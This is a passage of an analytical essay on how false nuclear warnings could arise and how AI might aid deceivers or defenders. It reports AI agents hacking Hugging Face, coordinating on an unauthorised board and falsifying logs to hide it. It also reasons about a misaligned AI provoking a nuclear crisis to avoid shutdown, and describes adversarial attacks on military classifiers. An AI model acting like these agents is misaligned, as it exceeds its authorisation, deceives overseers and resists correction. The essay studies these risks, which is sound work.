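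A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in roughly an hour and a half to two hours, so if an enemy destroys one, the gap it leaves keeps moving and the next satellite soon covers the same ground. An enemy would gain little from shooting down one or two, and the victim could wait and find out why the loss had happened. The enemy would have to destroy dozens of satellites to blind the whole system. Such a broad attack would alarm the victim much more, and the alarm would be more justified.

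Having many satellites gives less protection against an attack on something they all share. The hackers who disabled Viasat's modems did not need to attack a satellite, and an intruder in a large fleet's control software might affect every satellite. A nuclear explosion in orbit could also disable many satellites at once, and The Space Force Journal argues that little could protect against one without a system that can intercept the weapon.

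The new satellites may also give an enemy more reason to attack them. Acton noted that warning satellites are probably the best existing way to detect the launch of hypersonic gliders, which are largely invisible to warning radars and can carry conventional warheads. A fleet that tracks such weapons well will be harder to destroy but more useful in a conventional war, so an enemy may attack it more often.

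The United States plans to put nuclear and conventional communications on separate satellites. Evolved Strategic Satcom will carry nuclear orders, with a first capability expected in 2031, and Protected Tactical Satcom will serve conventional forces at nearly 20 times the data rate. An enemy could then disrupt communications with ships and aircraft without affecting nuclear command. But *Reversal of nuclear-conventional entanglement in outer space* points out that this makes the conventional satellites more tempting targets, because attacking them would carry less risk of nuclear war. The enemy would also have to know which satellites were which. If it hit a nuclear one by mistake, the United States might find a conventional motive even harder to believe than it would today, because that satellite would no longer serve conventional forces.

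## Could a call between leaders expose a false warning in time?

A president who has just lost a warning satellite, or whose officers see missiles on their screens, could ask the rival leader what is happening. Washington and Moscow have had a direct line for such questions since 1963. It began as a teletype, which prints typed messages at the other end, rather than the red telephone of popular culture.

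*The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) traces the idea of a hotline to 1958, when Thomas Schelling and a magazine editor, Jess Gorkin, suggested it to American officials. Negotiations stalled until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 made the need obvious. The first plan was for a telephone, but officials feared that live conversation would lead to hasty decisions, outbursts and mistranslations. The two governments signed the agreement on 20 June 1963, and the line opened on 30 August, according to Miller (2020).

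The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* dates the first two satellite circuits to January 1978 and fax machines to 1986. Fax let leaders send maps and charts as well as words. The line switched to email in 2008, with satellites as the main link and a fibre-optic cable as backup, according to IEEE-USA InSight. The cable would matter if someone attacked satellites during a war.

### The messages of June 1967

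The first real use came during the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* counts 20 messages between President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, from 5 to 10 June. Clerks noted the times on each message, as *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin* (Johnson, 1967) and the Office of the Historian's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* show.

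| Date | Soviet message (Washington time) | Reached Johnson | Next American message reached Moscow | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June | Arrived 7:59 a.m. | Not recorded | 8:59 a.m. | 1 hour |
| 6 June | Sent 6:07 p.m. | 6:15 p.m. | 8:28 p.m. | 2 hours 21 minutes |
| 7 June | Sent 8:18 a.m. | 8:34 a.m. | 11:25 a.m. | 3 hours 7 minutes |

Transmitting the Soviet message on 6 June took much less time than answering it. The message arrived in three minutes, and a translator had a first English version two minutes later. Johnson then spent 46 minutes with his advisers. After he approved a reply, another 38 minutes passed before the operators sent it.

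Nobody in these exchanges thought missiles were in flight, so both sides could probably have gone faster. But Simon and Simon think the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, approved most or all of Kosygin's messages, and a committee needs time even in an emergency. They consider the line a poor channel for negotiating in a crisis, partly because leaders using it move faster than the diplomats who normally gather information for them.

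The hotline was better suited to a short explanation. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty. Johnson used the hotline to tell Kosygin that American carrier aircraft were flying to the scene only to investigate. The Soviet navy had ships in the Mediterranean, and the message gave Moscow an innocent reason for the flight before anyone there had to guess its purpose.

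### A code for false alarms

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to reduce the risk of nuclear war, in which they promised to notify each other of certain dangerous events. A protocol of September 1976 shortened these notices to a code word and a number. American officials called such a notice a NUCFLASH. The Department of Defense's *Communications Between the US and USSR In Time of Crisis* (1977) lists them all.

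| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ATOM 111 | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident may have set off a nuclear weapon |
| ATOM 222 | Missile warning systems have detected unidentified objects |
| ATOM 333 | Something is interfering with missile warning systems or their communications |
| ATOM 444 | A failed launch has sent a missile without a nuclear weapon beyond national territory, or may do so |
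| ATOM 555 | The sender has detected an unexplained nuclear incident and asks for clarification |
| ATOM 666 | An unexplained nuclear incident has occurred, and the sender does not want its own actions misread |

Each side already held the full text for each code. A government that received 222, 333 or 555 had to urgently send any relevant information it had. The wording of 333 is broad enough to cover spoofing and data injection, so a government that caught an intruder in its warning network could tell the other side within minutes.

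The protocol took effect in March 1977 and may have stayed entirely secret until 2013, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). American procedures probably would not have led officers to use it during a false alarm. A White House table from February 1977, in Brzezinski's papers, reserved the NUCFLASH conference for reports of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained launch or nuclear explosion. A possible missile attack led to a threat assessment conference, which did not include the president. Only he or a few senior officials acting for him could approve a hotline message. The table dates from six weeks before the protocol took effect, so officials may have changed the procedures afterwards.

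### Against the clock

The Department of Defense estimated in 1977 that a NUCFLASH message of two or three sentences could reach Moscow within five minutes of the president's approval. Official translations of incoming messages had taken about ten minutes. If officers needed six minutes to decide that a warning was serious, an ordinary question would reach the Soviet leader, in Russian, about 21 minutes after the launch. Even an instant reply would take another 15 minutes, by which time a land-based missile would have landed.

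A code needs no translation, and in June 1967 a rough translation took as little as two minutes. If Moscow spent five minutes checking whether its own forces had fired anything, its reply could reach the president about 23 minutes after launch, some seven minutes before impact. That would still be too late if the missile came from a nearby submarine, and probably too late if the president wanted to fire his silo missiles before they were destroyed. Email has cut the transmission time, but officials must still find the leader, establish the facts and translate the answer.

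Asking also carries a risk, because it reveals to the other side that American officers see an attack and that the president may be about to respond. A leader who knows he has launched nothing might put his own forces on higher alert in case the Americans fire by mistake.

### Brezhnev's protest

When NORAD received a false missile warning on 9 November 1979, the ATOM codes had been in force for more than two years. Officers dismissed the alarm within minutes, and there is no sign that anyone sent a code. Brezhnev protested five days later through his ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. According to documents published by the National Security Archive, he was especially worried by press reports that top American leaders had not heard about the warning at the time.

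Marshal Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet affairs, thought this worry reasonable. He wrote privately that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that his colleagues' complacency disturbed him. The Pentagon preferred a sharper reply. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, approved that version by accident and did not want to reopen the matter. On 4 December a mid-ranking official gave the Soviet embassy the reply, which called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that American forces were under reliable control. Moscow complained on 19 December that it had not been looking for an argument.

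The delay proves little, because the danger had passed before Brezhnev wrote. The tone of the reply is more discouraging, because Washington rebuked Moscow even though it had an innocent explanation. NATO was debating new nuclear missiles for Europe, and the State Department feared that the Soviet Union would use the incident to cast doubt on American control of nuclear weapons. It therefore briefed the allies before answering Brezhnev. A government that had to admit a mistake during a crisis would have even more reason to be guarded.

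### What a denial is worth

Even if the call goes through in time, the other leader's denial that he has launched anything would barely change the odds of an attack. An innocent leader would deny it, and so would one who had just ordered an attack and wanted to delay the response. Bayes' rule gives little weight to a statement that is about equally likely in both cases. In the earlier crisis example, a single satellite alarm meant a 50 per cent chance of attack, and the chance would still be about 50 per cent after the denial.

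An innocent leader can make an attack seem less likely by showing restraint that an attacker would find hard to imitate. He might leave his bombers parked in the open and order his mobile missiles to stay in their garrisons. To use invented figures, if innocent leaders could demonstrate this restraint nine times out of ten and attackers only once in ten, seeing it would lower the chance of attack from 50 to 10 per cent. The president would need to see the evidence through his own satellites, since a guilty leader could send doctored pictures as easily as a false denial.

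A leader can also make a claim that the other side can soon check on radar. If he says the rocket is a research flight and names the area of sea where it will fall, officers can watch whether it heads there. Norway gave this kind of notice before its 1995 launch, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crew.

Several agreements are meant to supply such information before anyone raises an alarm. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, which exchange routine notices so that leaders do not have to. Under a 1988 agreement, each country gives the other at least 24 hours' notice of launches of long-range land-based and submarine missiles, including the planned impact area. A country could in theory use advance notice to disguise an attack, but only one involving a launch or two.

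In the most ambitious plan, Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed in June 2000 to open a centre in Moscow where American and Russian officers would sit together and share data from their warning systems. Disputes over taxes and legal liability held it up, and it never opened.

The notification channel has survived very poor relations. In November 2024 Russia used it to tell the United States shortly before firing a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine, although the 1988 agreement covers only longer-range missiles and those on submarines. That agreement did not lapse when New START, a separate arms control treaty, expired in February 2026. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether both sides have sent every notice since then, because the two governments seldom publish them. The hotline has no expiry date either, but even if it works, a leader might be slow to answer.

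The Moscow centre would probably have helped most against a third party trying to set the two countries against each other. If the third party fired a rocket, neither country would have a reason to hide what its satellites had recorded. An intruder who falsified one country's data would have to falsify the other's as well. The centre would have helped less if each country suspected the other of attacking, since each would control the data it supplied.

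### Forged messages and forged voices

The line between Washington and Moscow carries text, so a cloned voice would be no use on it. Before sending a message, the Pentagon's duty officer had to contact the White House Situation Room and confirm that the text was authentic and had the president's approval. The operators at both ends were also in touch hourly, according to the Department of Defense, so a forger would have had to fool people who knew the line and each other well.

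The original machines encrypted messages with a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message, which each country delivered on tape through its embassy. This keeps a message secret but does not by itself stop someone from altering it. If the message p and the key k are strings of bits, the machine sends

c = p ⊕ k

where ⊕ means "flip each bit of p wherever k has a 1". An intruder on the cable who correctly guessed that p was ATOM 222 could replace c with c ⊕ p ⊕ p′, where p′ is ATOM 444. The machine in Moscow would decode this as ATOM 444, and the intruder would never have needed the key. He would have needed control of the circuit at that moment, and the details that followed would probably have exposed him. Modern encryption can add a check that reveals any alteration, but the present system's design is not public.

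Presidents also talk by secure telephone and video, on links separate from the hotline. A forged voice is a greater danger there, as Pakistan learned from the 2008 hoax call. Calling back on a known number is a good defence, but it uses some of the few minutes available. Even perfect authentication proves only who sent a message, and the sender may be lying or deceived.

### Weaker lines in Asia

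India and Pakistan have a telephone line between their senior military operations officers, who used it to arrange the ceasefire of 10 May 2025. The two countries have also agreed to notify each other of ballistic missile tests, but not of cruise missile tests. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan, where it crashed within minutes. Despite the telephone line, India did not explain the accident in time. It publicly admitted the accident two days later, and Pakistan complained that it had not been told at once.

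The United States and China also have hotlines between their leaders and between their armed forces, but China has sometimes refused to use them. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two countries had no equivalent of the 1988 agreement when China fired a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024, although China gave the United States some notice.

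On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced plans for a regular dialogue on AI risks and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The two governments used different terms for the subject. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American statement on "SI", for "super intelligence", and the Chinese one on "AI".

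Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on 10 November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. There is no public sign that the channel is operating.

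Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told VOA that both leaders should quickly hear of an incident affecting nuclear command systems. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent that breaks into computers in either country. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he says each government would first need to make its companies report such incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to be reported.

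The company also has to notice what its agents have done before its government can tell the other side. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide it. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, but according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company didn't discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If they had entered a Chinese warning network instead, with the same delay, Washington would not have known to tell Beijing about them until a week after the attack ended.

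## What would AI change for the deceiver and for the defender?

In 2025 three RAND Corporation researchers examined whether AI could cause human extinction, including through nuclear war. Their report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, describes three ways AI might lead to the use of nuclear weapons, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). A government might deliberately bring AI into its nuclear decisions, an AI might take control of those decisions without permission, or an AI might deceive the people who make them.

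The researchers call the deception "soft" if it uses messages about an adversary to convince leaders that a strike is necessary, and "hard" if it manipulates technical data or signals. Forged intelligence is therefore soft, and data injection is hard.

### What an AI would need

Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the study, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* why his team does not expect nuclear war to kill everyone. Even if an AI fired all of the more than 12,000 warheads held by nine countries, people live in too many places for the explosions to reach everybody. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland. Vermeer still calls such a war "cataclysmic".

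The team listed four things an AI would need to cause extinction. An AI would need much less to deceive a government into launching nuclear weapons.

| Requirement | For extinction | For a nuclear war begun by deception |
|---|---|---|
| A goal of wiping out humanity | Yes | No, because another aim or a mistake could be enough |
| Control of key physical systems, such as launchers | Yes | No, because the deceived government would fire its own weapons |
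| The ability to persuade people and hide its actions | Yes, until everyone is dead | Yes, for minutes with false warning data, or perhaps weeks with forged intelligence |
| The ability to keep running without people | Yes | No, unless it wants to survive the war |

RAND's doubts about extinction therefore offer little reassurance about nuclear war. RAND also examined only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try.

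Geist and Lohn based their 2018 RAND paper on three workshops with nuclear and AI specialists, whose opinions they sorted into three groups. "Complacents" thought nuclear war too complex for AI to make much difference. "Alarmists" thought AI could upset the nuclear balance and wanted to keep it out of nuclear decisions. "Subversionists" worried mainly that an enemy could trick the AI. In *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?*, a summary for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Lohn and Geist (2018) warned that AI could make nuclear war more likely without ever controlling a weapon. RAND's *Military Deception* (2019) begins with an example from the film *WarGames*, in which a computer fills NORAD's screens with a simulated Soviet attack.

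### An attacker outside the system

A deceiver's forgeries have to be consistent with one another. Thirty forged items, such as cloned voices, doctored satellite images and leaked orders, make 435 pairs, and a contradiction in any pair could expose the whole scheme. A few human forgers would struggle to check every pair, but an AI could check each new item against the rest. It could also improvise answers to questions the forgers did not foresee.

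AI helps less with facts that the deceiver cannot see, such as which radar is under repair on the night of a faked mass raid. That information has to come from inside the network or from someone who works there.

AI has become much better at breaking into ordinary networks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over. A human would need around 20 hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts. In May 2026 AISI reported that a newer version had finished in six of ten. That version also solved a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely,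 and companies have released newer models since.

These simulated networks had no active defenders or security monitoring, as The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* points out. After the first tests, AISI concluded only that the model could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had access to the network.

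A rough calculation shows how much the missing defenders matter. If all 32 steps were equally hard, finishing six times in ten would mean succeeding at about 98.4 per cent of them. At that rate an attack with 100 steps would succeed about 20 per cent of the time. In a test, the attacker can simply try again. If real defenders had a 2 per cent chance of noticing each step, the chance of completing all 100 unnoticed would fall to less than 3 per cent. (The 100 steps and the 2 per cent are invented, and real steps differ in difficulty.)

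Missile warning networks are also probably disconnected from the internet. An AI might persuade or pay an insider to let it in, but the plan would then depend on someone who could report it. The AI would have to work with unusual equipment about which little is public. Lindsay's objection that an intruder cannot rehearse on a copy of the target still applies, although AI might help build a partial copy from stolen documents.

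The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is better evidence of how AI agents cooperate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, from METR, an institute that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated it at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that the agents had used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

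Deceiving a warning system might require this sort of teamwork, because someone has to falsify several data feeds, answer telephones and spread supporting rumours at the same time. A large group of agents could supply the labour, though not the inside knowledge. But Hugging Face is a commercial website that anyone can reach, unlike a warning centre. Agents that coordinate by sending tens of thousands of messages also give a defender more to notice.

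### AI among the analysts

If the defender uses AI to interpret sensor data or intelligence, a deceiver can try to mislead that AI instead. Geist and Lohn describe three ways to do this. An attacker can hack the computers around the AI and change its inputs or answers. An attacker can also corrupt its training data, for instance by planting false examples in public data. The third way is to give the trained system an input designed to make it err, which is worrying because the attacker may not need access to the system.

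The best-known demonstrations use pictures. Researchers have changed images so slightly that people could not see the difference, yet the software put them in whatever category the researchers chose. A simplified classifier shows how this is possible. Suppose it multiplies the brightness of each of a million pixels by a weight, adds up the results, and reports a missile launcher if the total is high enough. The weights may be positive or negative, and each has a size of 0.001. Someone who knows them can brighten every pixel with a positive weight by one level and darken every pixel with a negative weight by one level. On a scale of 256 levels nobody would notice, but the total rises by

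1,000,000 × 1 × 0.001 = 1,000

Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the total by only about 1. Modern classifiers are more complicated, but they have a similar weakness.

A deceiver who cannot edit a satellite's pictures has to alter the scene it photographs, which is harder because his pattern must still work from a different angle, in different light and through haze. Geist and Lohn accept that such attacks may be more difficult in nuclear matters. An adversary might have to move forces in a particular pattern, or issue statements in a particular order, without knowing exactly which inputs the AI uses. A state could also use its peacetime behaviour to teach the AI a false precedent.

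Language models that summarise intelligence give deceivers another opportunity, because a summary can hide where its claims came from. Suppose an official thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a rival is about to attack. Three reports of missile units leaving their bases arrive, each five times as likely before an attack as at other times. If the reports are independent, the odds of an attack are multiplied by 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, and the chance rises to about 56 per cent. If all three repeat one forged post, the odds should be multiplied by five at most, which gives about 5 per cent. The official could not tell which case applies from a summary that reads "several sources report movements". A human analyst can also mistake one source for several, but a model can repeat the error in every summary it writes that day.

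Models can also be wrong when no one is deceiving them. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) notes that armed forces are adopting civilian language models trained largely on the open internet, which is poor preparation for high-stakes tasks that require accuracy. Training them on military data would not fully solve the problem, because no two wars are the same. No wrong AI summary is publicly known to have contributed to a nuclear alert, so for now this danger is inferred from how the models behave elsewhere.

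### Would anyone defer to the machine?

In 2017, some workshop participants were sure that people would not let a computer influence decisions about nuclear war, while others could imagine growing comfortable with it, and their views seemed to vary with age. Geist and Lohn expected that once an AI could beat people at military wargames, commanders would treat its advice as at least equal to a human adviser's. They warned that such trust might be unjustified, because skill at a game is little evidence of good judgement about nuclear war. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023), a study by the American research organisation CNA, also identifies human trust in AI as a source of nuclear risk.

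A commentary in AI Frontiers argues, by contrast, that political leaders are too confident in their own judgement to let AI make a decision as important as using nuclear weapons, and that voters would not accept it. Only 3 per cent of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". The commentary also cites a study of more than 9,000 requests for AI projects that the Chinese armed forces published, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

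This is convincing about the launch decision, and it is a good reason to be cautious about simulations in which language models play the leader, such as a King's College London study in which the models used nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time. But a president who would never ask a chatbot whether to fire may still receive a briefing that contains an AI's conclusions, probably without knowing which sentences a model drafted. Duty officers and analysts would then decide whether to trust the AI, and they have less time than a politician and less reason to think they know better than the AI. The Patriot crews in Iraq deferred to their software in this way.

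### What the rules require of humans

General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, said in October 2024 that AI would help the command sort large amounts of data and improve its decision-making, but must never make the decisions. The Arms Control Association also expects AI to play a larger role in supporting nuclear decisions.

The following month Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Section 1638 of America's defence authorisation act for 2025 also calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, according to AI Frontiers.

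These rules address the fear that a machine might launch weapons by itself. They do little against false information, because a human makes the decision in every deception described so far. Requiring the president to decide gives him no evidence beyond what his officers show him.

A warning display that a forger controls can look the same whether or not missiles are coming, so even an experienced operator who sees only that display cannot tell which is true. In 1983, Petrov correctly judged an alarm to be false because he could draw on knowledge that was not on his screen.

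Human control would protect better against deception if it began earlier in the chain. Officers could look at the raw sensor data before they see the AI's assessment, and telephone a radar crew whose readings the AI had not processed. Neither the Biden–Xi statement nor a human's final approval guarantees these checks. The checks would also take time, which commanders hope AI will save.

### What the defender gains

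AI could also make deception harder. Geist and Lohn thought it might make warning systems more reliable, and so reduce the risk that leaders would fire after a malfunction like the one in 1983. The Arms Control Association expects AI to help detect and track an adversary's forces more consistently. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) adds that AI could help assess the size and targets of an attack.

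Much of AI's benefit to the defender would come from comparing sources faster than people can. Software could check each satellite report of a missile against every radar as the missile came into range. A program trained on a network's normal behavior can also flag an unusual connection or a sensor whose noise has suddenly become too regular. If satellite images were already available, a program given the pattern of the false warship tracks might repeat in minutes the comparison that exposed them.

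If AI lets officers see in one minute rather than six that a warning contradicts itself, a president facing a 30-minute attack has five more minutes to decide. But AI cannot shorten the wait for radar confirmation, because the missile must first rise above the horizon and no analysis of the satellite data alone can replace the radar's measurement. New weapons may also cancel out the time AI saves. AI Frontiers estimates that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons, which warning systems detect later than ordinary missiles, could cut the time for a decision from 15–30 minutes to less than ten.

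The AI must also be trained to recognise a nuclear attack, and nobody has any real examples. Geist and Lohn suggest using simulations, wargames and exercises, and point out that human officers also have to learn without real examples. But this training data would reflect how exercise planners imagine an attack. If an intruder released stolen exercise data into the live system, the forgery would match the training data almost exactly, so the AI might rate it as more convincing than a real attack.

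A system trained to reject false alarms can also reject a true one. Geist and Lohn describe an adversary who believes he has found a pattern of launches that the defender's AI will judge harmless even as the missiles approach. Even if he is wrong, he might start a war by acting on that belief. Geist and Lohn expected the danger to be greatest just after armed forces adopt a new capability, when nobody yet understands its mistakes, but they thought AI might eventually make fewer errors than people. NTI wants AI to be more transparent, less likely to fail and better at explaining its conclusions before governments consider it for nuclear weapons systems.

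AI probably helps the defender more than the deceiver when the defender has several independent sensors and keeps people looking at their raw data. It helps the deceiver more when a government relies on public information, or when one AI system processes every source, because a single error in that system could then affect them all.

### Why would an AI want a nuclear war?

A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might still have good reason to avoid nuclear war. It runs on chips in data centres that depend on people for electricity, cooling, spare parts and maintenance. Vermeer's team wrote that in a deadly pandemic, the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died. A large nuclear war could also shut it down by destroying power stations, factories and the cities where engineers live, which would leave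 an AI with long-term plans unable to carry them out.

This argument would weaken if robots could run power stations and chip factories without people. It also doesn't apply to humans who use AI to deceive. A terrorist group may not care what happens to data centres, and a state may believe the war will stay far away.

A misaligned AI might also want a crisis without wanting a war. A nuclear scare could distract a government that was about to shut the AI down, or persuade it to give AI systems more authority because events were moving too fast for people. Suppose a crisis that stayed limited would raise the AI's chance of achieving its goal from 50 to 60 per cent, while a nuclear war would reduce it to zero. If q is the chance that the crisis becomes a war, provoking it makes sense only if

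(1 − q) × 10 > q × 50

which means that q must be below one in six. The numbers are invented, but they show that the AI could gain from taking a risk that everyone else would find intolerable. It could also misjudge the risk, as governments have done, because how leaders would react in a nuclear crisis is hard for anyone to predict. An AI that could obtain the same benefits more safely, by copying itself elsewhere or staying hidden, would have little reason to choose this method. A crisis would also draw the attention of every intelligence service to what had caused it.

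An AI could also cause a crisis while pursuing something unrelated. A false warning can happen by accident, as it did in November 1979 because of test software, although Vermeer writes that none of his team's extinction scenarios could. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to work out how to get past a hacking evaluation. Agents with a similarly narrow aim might enter a military network because it held something useful to them, and change or delete records without considering who relied on them.

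Such an accident would probably not produce a believable attack. AI agents that were not trying to imitate missiles would have no reason to make the satellite and radar data match, and officers have usually recognised stray data within minutes. The intrusion might do more harm than the false records if a government in a crisis found hundreds of foreign AI agents in its warning network and took them for the first step in an attack.
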